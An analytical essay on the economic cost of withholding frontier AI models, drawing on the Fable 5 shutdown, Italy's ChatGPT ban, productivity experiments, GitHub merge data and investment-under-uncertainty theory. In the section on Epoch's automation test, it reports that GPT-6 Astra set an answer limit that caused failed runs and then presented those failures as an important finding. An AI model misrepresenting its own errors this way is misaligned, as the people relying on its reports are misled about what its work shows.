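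Workers report gains in their own productivity more often than benefits to their organisation. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025. In May, Gallup found a similar split among employees at organisations that had introduced AI. 65% said it had helped their productivity, and 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Surveys would find much the same at firms on the downward part of a productivity J-curve, where gains come later, and at firms where AI will never do more than speed up minor tasks such as email.

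### What gets in the way

A lack of *skills* is one obstacle. In a 2025 global survey of researchers, 58% used AI tools in their work but only 27% thought they had adequate training (cited in Aiken et al., 2026). Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of AI users whose employer had formally trained them saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without such training. Training may not explain the whole difference, because employers may train the people whose jobs suit AI best.

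Reorganising work is harder than arranging a training course. Only 26% of American employees told Gallup in August that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. In McKinsey's survey, about 6% of respondents were "high performers", who said that AI contributed at least 5% of operating profit and brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work is done, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. High performers were also more likely to have organised their company's data for AI tools to use. This fits the history of factory electrification, but the group has only 92 members, who judged their own success, and profitable companies may have more money to spend on redesigning work.

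*Trust* has at least two parts. People may doubt the quality of AI's output. Only 22% of the American researchers in the survey that Aiken and colleagues cite thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Employees may also distrust what their employer will do with the time saved. Where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expected more from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

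Someone also has to check the results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. If a model proposes hypotheses faster than a laboratory can test them, speeding up the early stages of research may do little more than lengthen the queue.

A hypothetical ten-week research project shows how experiments can limit the value of a better model. The project needs four weeks of desk work (reading, planning and analysis) and six weeks of experiments. A model that halves the desk work shortens the project to eight weeks, and a better model that cuts the desk work by three-quarters shortens it to seven. A laboratory that loses the better model therefore takes eight weeks instead of seven, although its desk work takes twice as long. Even a perfect model could not get the project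 below six weeks unless it also reduced the number of experiments.

A better model might also reduce the time people spend checking, by suggesting fewer bad experiments or making fewer mistakes for them to catch. In software, checking already takes less work because automatic tests catch many errors. Slow checking is therefore a reason to think model quality is unimportant only where a better model wouldn't speed it up.

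The surveys are also weak evidence about the effect of restricting access, because nearly all of these respondents could already buy very capable models and so had little reason to name access as a problem.

### Price and scarce computing capacity

Cost already limits some of the AI use that access restrictions would limit. About one in five respondents told McKinsey that their organisation had held back its use of AI because of operating costs, which include the charge for each token a model reads or writes. High performers reported cost limits on software coding agents about three times as often as other respondents. McKinsey's Michael Chui explained that the price per token had fallen but firms' consumption had risen faster, especially in agentic software development and complex reasoning, the work that benefits most from frontier models. These firms have clearly worked last year's models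 into their operations, since they would use more AI if it cost less.

The price reflects a shortage of chips. In *Cut Off*, an essay he wrote after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Leicht calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game. Microsoft can sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, but a frontier model needs a lot of computing power for every extra answer, and the leading developers keep running short of it. He thinks efficiency gains won't end the shortage, because they make last year's capabilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive.

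If Leicht is right, a restriction partly moves use from one customer to another. Suppose a developer can serve 100 customers, who each get $10,000 a month of value from the model, and another 50 are waiting who would each get $6,000. A rule bars 20 of the 100. If the capacity they used stood idle, users would lose $200,000 a month. If 20 of those waiting take it over, they gain $120,000, and the net loss is $80,000.

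If no other customers are waiting for the capacity in this example, the whole $200,000 is lost. The June directive also left fewer uses for the freed capacity, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone and the chips could at best run its older models. Over several years, capacity can also change, because companies build data centres for the customers they expect to have. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies worldwide will put more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital spending in 2026.

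Who gets the capacity matters as well as how much use remains. Leicht expects American firms to come first, followed by whoever can pay the most or has the lawyers to get on the approved list. He objects to this shift in access, arguing that restricting frontier models hurts start-ups and "ambitious deployers", and that people find out how they want to live and work with AI through wide deployment. His remedies include building more data centres and strengthening the world's defences against misuse, so that developers have less reason to hold models back.

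### Does slow adoption make a short delay cheap?

Lack of access to the best model is probably not what holds back the typical firm. Most of its AI use consists of writing, searching and summarising, which models could do reasonably well a year ago, and its difficulties are with training, planning and checking. During the June shutdown it could do the same work with Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Census figures show no visible setback either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the months up to early May, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within half a year. The actual share in the latest survey is 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier, even though the June controls fell in between. But a firm that switched to a weaker model would still have counted as using AI, so these figures don't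 measure the loss that the controls were most likely to cause.

The typical firm is also a poor guide to the total. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that these workers account for more than half of all the hours saved. If a weaker model cut their time savings by a fifth and didn't affect anyone else's, the total would fall by about a tenth, although 91% of workers would notice no difference. When they valued each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the value. The hours are the workers' own estimates, and nobody recorded which models they used, so some heavy users may save their eight hours with a cheap model. Still, some McKinsey respondents hit cost limits on coding agents, which suggests that many of the heaviest users want the strongest model they can get.

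A delay also postpones learning, because firms find out what a new model is good for by trying it on their own work. Much of this learning starts with employees rather than management. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found employees using AI for their tasks in some firms that had not formally adopted it. Most of what they learn on an older model, including how to write a clear request and which outputs to check, will carry over to a newer one. But they cannot use the older model to discover what only the newer one can do, and a firm needs to know this before it redesigns anything around the newer model. This loss seems small if the delay is only a few weeks.

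Over longer periods, the effect of delayed access depends on why firms lag behind. Suppose two firms each use AI about a year behind the frontier. Firm A is still working through a backlog of uses for models it already has, so it loses nothing if a new model arrives three months late. Firm B starts work on each model as soon as it can get it, but then needs a year for security reviews, testing and retraining, so the same delay makes it finish three months late. Both firms would look equally slow in a survey. The obstacles that respondents name, such as missing plans and skills, suggest that most firms are like A, though banks and hospitals with formal approval procedures may be closer to B.

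For a firm that puts new models to use at once, the loss from a restriction depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose the firm's yearly gain from AI rises by $1.2 million each year as models improve. Using a model three months older for a single month would cost it about $25,000, while a standing rule that kept it three months behind would cost it $300,000 every year.

Public access to Fable 5 came back after 19 days, so nearly everyone lost relatively little. Anthropic also built limits on biology and chemistry into the model, and these had no end date. If laboratory testing is what slows biologists and chemists down, they may lose less from an open-ended limit than a software company would from a much shorter one, but nobody has measured this.

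## What do users lose when the best model is taken away?

For most everyday work, people who lose the strongest model probably lose a few per cent of their working time at most, because the next-best model does that work nearly as well. An experiment with professionals and a study of the Fable 5 shutdown both suggest this. Neither provides much evidence about difficult tasks that only the strongest model can do, which may be worth more than all the everyday work combined.

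The loss depends on the gap between the withheld model and the next-best one. Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to summarise a contract by hand, 20 minutes with last year's model and 18 with the newest. Without the newest model she loses 2 minutes, although it saves her 42 compared with working by hand. But if last year's model cannot summarise the contract, she loses all 42.

### Losing a chatbot altogether: Italy in 2023

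At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. Italians lost access to ChatGPT entirely, whereas Anthropic's customers in June 2026 still had the company's older models. People in neighbouring countries kept ChatGPT, so economists could compare them with Italians. Two teams compared software developers, using public records of activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

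Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on how often Italians produced code or on its quality, although Italians closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests). For the first two working days of the ban, less experienced developers, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something, and projects accepted a larger share of their changes. Perhaps the ChatGPT of 2023 had given them faulty code that took time to repair, or had distracted them.

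In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Italians' output, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposals to add code, fell by 6.4% when they lost ChatGPT. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, and they reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more once ChatGPT came back. In this study the least experienced developers gained the most output from ChatGPT, the reverse of Kreitmeir and Raschky's four-day result. Both results could be right if beginners work better for a few days without a flawed assistant and then get stuck, but neither team tested this.

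The loss would probably be larger than 6.4% if developers had no AI at all. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, still worked in Italy, and some developers presumably never used ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Google searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, which both hide a user's location, though Bonabi and colleagues doubt that such workarounds changed their own results much. In a field experiment that Bonabi and colleagues cite, developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks than those without it.

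*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on share prices. During the ban, Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones. Smaller and younger companies lost more, while the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

A 9% fall is far too large to reflect only a month's lost work. Four weeks are one-thirteenth of a year, so if investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, losing all its profit for those weeks would lower its value by only about 0.5%. Prices did not clearly recover in the two months after the ban, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had become less confident about how Italy would regulate AI. If so, most of the 9% is a dynamic cost. The team's evidence on daily work is more modest. In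 *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

### A newer model against an older one

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, compared 13 AI models in an experiment whose plan was publicly registered in advance. Merali randomly assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of the models or no AI. They did tasks from their own fields, such as correcting a junior colleague's error-filled report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece. A task took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a good one, so it paid to be both quick and careful.

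People needed 8% less time for each year of progress in the models. The gain was 10.7% a year on analysis and writing tasks, but only 4.8% on "agentic" tasks, which involved several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% gain could be due to chance, and it rises to about 9.6% when Merali adjusts for participants' backgrounds, so the gap between the two kinds of task may be smaller than it looks.

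These rates give a rough estimate of the time lost to a six-month delay. Merali estimates that the time a task takes falls by about 0.69% for each month later a model is released. Someone using a model six months older therefore needs e^(6 × 0.0069) = 1.042 times as long, or 4.2% more time.

| Kind of task | Time saved per year of model progress | Extra time with a model six months older | Extra time on a 26-minute task |
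|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 8% | 4.2% | 1.1 minutes |
| Analysis and writing | 10.7% | 5.9% | 1.5 minutes |
| Agentic | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0.6 minutes |
| Agentic, adjusted for background | 9.6% | 5.2% | 1.3 minutes |

A consultant who spends 20 hours a week on such tasks would lose about 50 minutes a week, though within Merali's margin of error the loss could be anywhere from about 3 minutes to an hour and 40 minutes.

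Even 50 minutes may be too high. Merali's calculation treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The 8% therefore combines the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one, and users lose only the second when a government or developer withholds the newest model. Among people who did have AI, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model was associated with 6% less time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

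However, participants worked in a plain chat window with few tools, and every model was from 2025 or earlier. The experiment may therefore miss much of what today's agents add, particularly on agentic tasks.

Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone. Their quality grades rose by about half a point out of 7 for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. But people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people working without it. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. A consultant who rewrites everything the model produces would therefore lose little quality by going back to an older model, while a firm that sends out the model's work unedited could lose a lot.

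The loss may also depend on the worker's skill. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators (Merali, 2024), a tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time per task by 12.3% overall, but by 21.1% for slower translators and only 4.9% for faster ones.

### The Fable 5 shutdown as an experiment

Release dates are a poor guide to what people lost in June 2026. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, so Merali's rate would predict a loss of about 0.3%. But Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

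Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the shutdown to test whether such a gap affects real work. On GitHub, a programmer proposes code for a project by opening a *pull request*, and whoever accepts it *merges* it into the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to the request naming the model it used, so Hua could see who had been using Fable 5 and what they did when they lost it.

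The study follows 297 developers who used Fable 5 during the three days it was available. The control group is 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 around the same time and never used Fable 5. Almost all the Fable 5 users stopped using it within a day of the directive. Before the directive, 82% of their requests were for Fable 5. During the shutdown, 0.9% were for Fable 5 and 75% were for Opus 4.8.

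Hua compared the groups with a method called *difference-in-differences*. If the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell by three points during the shutdown and the control group's fell by two, the method attributes one point to the loss of Fable 5. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The equation is:

Y = developer effect + day effect + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + error

*Y* is 1 if a request reached the project within seven days and 0 otherwise. The developer effect removes lasting differences between developers, and the day effect removes anything that affected everyone on the same date. *P0*, *P1* and *P3* mark requests from Fable 5 users in the two weeks before the model's release, the three days they had it, and the two weeks after it came back. The shutdown is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

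That average was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, which is compatible with no benefit or a modest one. The coefficient β₀ serves as a check. It should be near zero, because users had no Fable 5 either before its release or during the shutdown. It was −2.6, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is not significantly different from zero but is larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

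Users did not choose Fable 5 for every request even when they could, and after it came back they chose it for only 27%. Averaged over the two periods with access, use was 54 percentage points higher than during the shutdown. Hua scaled up the estimate to account for this partial use, giving a gain of 2.7 points per request that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0).

The shutdown was short, so Hua also looked at five upgrades between April and September 2026 in which developers moved to a newer Claude model. Hua compared the work of 1,208 developers in the week before each release with their work in the week after.

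| Outcome | With Fable 5, compared with the shutdown | After moving to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Time from request to merge | +8.4% (−9.0 to +29.2) | +2.4% (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Requests merged per developer per week | no reliable estimate | +2.4% (−4.9 to +10.2) |
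| Requests that failed an automatic check | no comparison group | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate fell slightly after each of the five upgrades. None of these drops was significant on its own. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the shutdown because developers chose when to switch. However, Hua notes that people who switch early may be better with new tools. That would make the upgrades look better than they were.

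Hua reran the shutdown analysis in many ways, and most versions gave an effect between 0 and 4 points. Only one result was significant, a gain of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). That version counted every request the developers opened, whether or not it named a model, and weighted each developer equally. With this many versions, one can easily come out significant by chance.

### What a merge does not measure

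The Fable 5 users got 93% of their requests merged within a week before Fable 5 existed, and 92% during the shutdown. A better model could only help with the remaining 8%, so an increase of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would be large. It would cut the number of requests that weren't merged in that time by about half.

A merge is also weak evidence that the work was good. Hua checked 2,019 requests and found that 95% were merged by their own authors and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical request waited less than half an hour. This suggests that many developers used requests to file their own work rather than to get it reviewed. The merge rate would therefore hardly change even if Fable 5's code was easier to maintain or had fewer hidden bugs.

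The number of merged requests also doesn't show how long the work took. If a developer needs 20 minutes to finish a feature with Fable 5 and 40 minutes with Opus 4.8, the feature counts as one merged request either way. The weekly count would rise if the developer spent the saved time on more code, but Hua's interval for that count runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. Merali's rate of 8% a year implies a gain of roughly 4% over six months of progress, which is well within that interval. Hua's null result therefore does not contradict Merali's rate, because the count is too noisy to detect a 4% gain.

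The sample is also narrow because Hua could see only public projects, which leaves out most commercial software. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests name the model in their description. During the shutdown, requests with a Claude line made up about 7% of the Fable 5 users' output, and Hua could not tell which tools they used for the rest. After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic capped it at half of subscribers' weekly allowance until 7 July, which helps explain why they used it less.

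The users also had only three days to learn what Fable 5 was good for. That was enough time to try it on tasks they already had in mind, but probably too little to think of new ones. The upgrade analysis has a similar problem because it stops a week after each release.

Hua thinks the results were flat mainly because developers mostly give coding agents work that the older model can already do. Developers' requests support this. After an upgrade, their descriptions were about as long as before and mentioned about as many files, and the share of new features did not rise compared with developers who had not switched. On this view, the extra benchmark points come from hard problems that developers rarely hand to an agent. If so, most developers lost little in June, and the loss fell on those with hard problems to hand over.

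### Where the newest model matters most

OpenAI recommends Astra for the "hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol for everyday work in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, even though their benchmark covers only fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and cybersecurity. These are the judgements of a seller and two commentators, but they agree with Hua's data that most tasks do not need the best model.

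A small difference between models can become large on long tasks. Suppose a single mistake makes a task fail. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a five-step task 95% of the time, and one that gets 98% right completes it 90% of the time. With 100 steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so the gap is probably smaller, but the more accurate model still does better.

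Some published figures show a sizeable gap in performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a model that succeeds on 72.6% of tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from OpenAI's limited preview in June, succeeds on 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. A user who had to go back to Sol would wait about 35 minutes longer per task and see about seven more failures in every 100 tasks. The extra wait matters little if the user is doing something else, but somebody has to notice and fix each failure.

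In *security* work, some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found might have stayed in the software without it. But a weaker model is sometimes enough, as Anthropic argued about the exploit behind the June directive. Which model is next best depends on what the restriction covers. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier, so a security team that lost all the closed models would fall back by about half a year.

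*Mathematics and science* contain many problems that a model either solves or does not. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A mathematician whose next-best model cannot find a proof has no proof until a better model arrives or somebody else finds one, so a figure such as 8% of her time does not measure her loss.

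Everyone can read a proof once it exists. If some mathematicians keep access to the best model, they may solve many of the problems that the others would have solved, so the others lose less than if they had to find every proof themselves. An engineer debugging her own company's software doesn't get this benefit, because nobody outside the company will debug it for her.

### Good enough to hand over

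In ordinary office work, a model's value also jumps when it becomes good enough to do a whole task. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from the researchers' own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the work by the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

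That does not mean the models did 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone had to know enough to recognize that the limit had caused the failures.

Once a model does a task well enough, people hand work over to it. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it lost Fable 5.1 and the next-best model was only slightly worse but fell short of the standard, its staff would have to make more of the charts themselves again.

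The November round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

On the tasks in that round, Epoch employees who lost the best model would probably have to make more corrections to each draft, but none would have to take back a job that AI was already doing. Epoch is one small organisation and the test has only a few tasks, so other employers may already have handed over more of their work and have more to lose.

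### One model withheld, or all of them

The June directive covered one company's two newest models. Customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, and the leading models are often close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170, and Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. A programmer who lost Fable 5.1 would have to use a model that scores about three points lower, while a mathematician would lose nothing by switching to Astra and might gain.

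A capability-based rule, such as the government review in the June executive order, could hold back several rival models at once if they passed its classified threshold together. Users would then have to use models below the threshold, which might be many months older. That could matter even to the consultant who barely notices losing one model out of four.

Switching also takes work, even when a rival model is equally good. A firm that has written instructions and tests for one model has to adapt them for another, and its staff have to learn which mistakes to look for in the new one. Hua's data are a poor measure of this work because most Fable 5 users went back to Opus 4.8, which they could use in the same tool, Claude Code.

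### How rare, hard tasks escape the studies

A small number of difficult tasks could account for most of the loss without showing up in any of these studies. Suppose a software firm gives its AI tools 1,000 tasks a month. On 990 routine tasks, the next-best model does just as well but takes two extra minutes of a developer's time per task, which comes to $1,980 at $60 an hour. The other 10 tasks are hard. The best model completes six of them and the next-best completes none, so without the best model an engineer has to spend 40 hours on each of those six. At the same hourly rate, that costs $14,400, or 88% of the total loss.

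A researcher who used Hua's method would probably find nothing unusual at this firm. If the engineers do the six tasks by hand, the code still reaches the project, but later. If they give up on the tasks, nobody opens a request, so the merge rate stays the same and the monthly count falls by 0.6%, while Hua's margin of error for the weekly count is many times larger. Merali's experiment would also miss these tasks, because it uses tasks that take 20 to 60 minutes and that participants can finish without AI.

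The result depends heavily on the assumption that the hard tasks are also hard for people. If an engineer could do each of the six in four hours, all six would cost only $1,440, less than the extra minutes on the routine work. Hua found that developers gave new models much the same work as old ones, which is some evidence that such hard tasks are rare, at least in public code and in the first week. But after a week few developers would know which of their abandoned projects had become possible.

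A better study would randomly give some developers the best model and others the next-best for several months, and record the hours they worked and the projects they decided not to attempt. This would be difficult because many developers may not use the model they are given. Hua cites a field experiment in which only 44% of the developers who received an AI coding tool at one company had adopted it after 29 weeks. The study would also need a very large sample, since the six tasks that matter might be done by only two or three people.

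When a restriction is temporary, users can postpone some hard tasks until the model is available again. A firm that expected Fable 5 to return could have put its six hard tasks aside for 19 days and lost only the delay, whereas a developer who loses two minutes on a routine task never gets them back. Postponing tasks this way is not possible when a restriction has no end date, or when a security team has to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

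## Does the risk of being cut off deter the investment that adoption needs?

American companies did not visibly buy less AI after the June shutdown. The share paying Anthropic rose that month and was higher still in October. But purchase records are weak evidence about deterred investment, because they leave out the projects that firms never start. The threat of restriction can stop firms from starting projects even if they are never cut off.

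### A project that depends on one model

A firm that rebuilds a process around a model spends money it cannot get back. Suppose the integration costs 10 and pays 4 a year for four years, a net gain of 6. Now add a 20% chance each year, from year two, that the firm permanently loses access. (For simplicity, a payment in year four counts as much as one in year one.)

| Year | Chance the firm still has the model | Expected payoff with no alternative | Expected payoff if the next-best model keeps three-quarters |
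|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 64% | 2.56 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 51% | 2.05 | 3.51 |
| Total, minus the cost of 10 | | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The risk of being cut off eliminates more than two-thirds of the project's gain if nothing can replace the model, but only about a sixth if the next-best model is good. Without a replacement, the project stops being worthwhile once the yearly risk passes about 31%, whereas with a good one it remains worthwhile even if the firm is certain to lose the best model after one year.

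A less profitable project stops being worthwhile at a lower risk of being cut off. If the same integration paid 3 a year, it would gain 2 without any risk, but a 20% risk with no alternative would turn that gain into an expected loss of 1.1.

The example treats the fallback as free, which it often isn't. *AI promise meets lock-in reality* (Wright, 2026) describes an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, in which 75% of those who had switched AI vendors or tried to in the past two years found it difficult. They blamed data that was hard to move, the need to validate a new model, compliance rules and technical lock-in. If the firm spends an extra 2 at the start to keep a second model ready, its expected gain is about 3.0. This is more than 1.8, but the firm pays the extra 2 even if it is never cut off.

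A permanent cut-off is also much worse than what happened in June. If the 20% risk were of losing the model for 19 days, the expected gain would be about 5.9 even with no alternative. That figure leaves out the disruption itself, which could be serious. In the IBM survey, 81% said a seven-day outage at their main AI provider would cause severe or critical disruption. Still, the example's 20% is not absurd. On 18 June, during the shutdown, the forecasting company FutureSearch put the chance that customers could use a model of this class in May 2027 at 85%, which leaves a 15% chance that they could not (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026).

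### Why firms wait

A firm may postpone a project even when the expected gain is positive, because making an investment it can't undo means giving up the chance to learn more first. Ben Bernanke explained this in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), and the standard textbook is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Suppose a firm will learn in a year whether it keeps access to a model. There is a 25% chance that the government withdraws the model for good and a 75% chance that access becomes secure. If the firm invests 10 now, it gains 6 if access becomes secure and loses 6 if the model is withdrawn, because it will have received only one payment of 4. Its average gain is 3. If it waits a year and invests only if access is secure, its average gain is 4.5, so it should wait. Making secure access more profitable would not change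 this, since both strategies would benefit equally. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle", meaning that only the bad outcomes affect the decision to wait.

Two features of AI make waiting less attractive. First, newer systems may replace the project four years from now, regardless of when it starts. A firm that waits would then get only three payments and gain 1.5 on average, so it should invest now. Second, a firm that is cut off may be able to switch to the next-best model. If that model keeps three-quarters of the payoff, investing now yields 5.25 on average and waiting yields 5.0, even when waiting does not shorten the project. Firms also learn some things about a model only by using it, so waiting may not teach them much.

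Economists have tested the theory mostly on political uncertainty. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook compared investment around national elections in 48 countries in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012) and found that firms invested about 4.8% less in election years. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion found in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016) that American firms cut investment when a newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty rose. The cuts were larger at firms whose investments were harder to reverse, as the theory predicts. But uncertainty often coincides with other conditions that reduce investment, and statistical controls may not fully account for them.

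The test closest to AI access involves a threat of higher US tariffs on Chinese goods that was never carried out. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States had to renew China's normal tariff rates every year. It always did, but Chinese exporters could not be sure that it would. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), estimate that the end of this threat accounts for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. The figure depends on their model of how exporters decide to enter a market. The exporters also had no comparable market to turn to, while a firm that loses Fable 5 can use a rival's model. Still, the case shows that a threat alone can have large effects.

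### What customers did after June

The best data on customers come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to American businesses and tracks what more than 85,000 of them spend. The table combines Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which covers June, with two later letters, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026).

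| Month in 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | AI-buying firms that use model-serving platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

Model-serving platforms let a firm choose among hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones, so Ramp treats their use as a rough sign of open-weight use. The share of AI-buying firms using these platforms grew slowly, by about 0.26 points a month between January and June and about 0.3 points a month over the next two months. In June, 96.4% of the firms using them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so firms were mostly adding open-weight models to the ones they already paid for.

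These figures count any payment, so they would not show a firm moving half its work elsewhere. Ramp's customers are also unusually keen on AI. In October, 56.8% paid for it, while only a quarter of businesses in the Census survey say they use it. But the spending data do not suggest a mass departure either. In the week to 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of what Ramp's customers spent on tokens.

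More firms now have several AI suppliers. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of firms paid both OpenAI and Anthropic at some point before the shutdown, twice the share a year earlier. By October it must have been at least 28.6%, because the two companies' shares added up to 85.4% while only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI. The trend began well before June, and Kharazian found in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the heaviest spenders were already using several vendors. Firms often pay for two models because different teams prefer different ones, so a second subscription is not necessarily a contingency plan, though it does make such a plan cheaper.

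Some evidence for a move to open-weight models looks stronger. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report by an investor in Anthropic, puts open-source models at 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but still at 4% of spending because they are cheap. That rise took place over a whole year, so the June order explains part of it at most. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pick among models, were already Chinese in the week before the order. Price seems to be the main reason, since Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48. Most of the senior leaders EY (2026) surveyed for its July report were rethinking their approach to AI because of token costs.

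The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 a day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model nobody could take away. Its shares rose by over 30% in a day, which shows that investors hoped customers would switch. Z.ai must have trained the model before the shutdown, though it could have written the advertising afterwards.

Surveys found widespread worry about depending on AI vendors, much of it before the shutdown. Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, had already found that 81% of enterprise leaders were at least a little concerned about depending on particular AI vendors. In the IBM survey, 72% said they would pay 20% more to keep several vendors, but IBM sells help with this problem, and respondents did not have to commit any money.

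Consultants advised clients to prepare for losing access to a model. Gartner's *First Take* urged companies to fund at least minimal backups, and Forrester's *Total Recall* recommended listing every workflow tied to a single model and testing replacements in advance. Forrester advised against switching to non-American suppliers, which are subject to their own governments and export controls. Nobody seems to have counted how many firms followed this advice.

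Forrester also thought the shutdown had done most companies little harm, because Fable 5 was so new that few had built it into their products. The June shutdown is a weak test of the theory because customers had only three days to invest in the model, so almost none had an investment to lose. A cut-off a year after launch would cause much larger losses.

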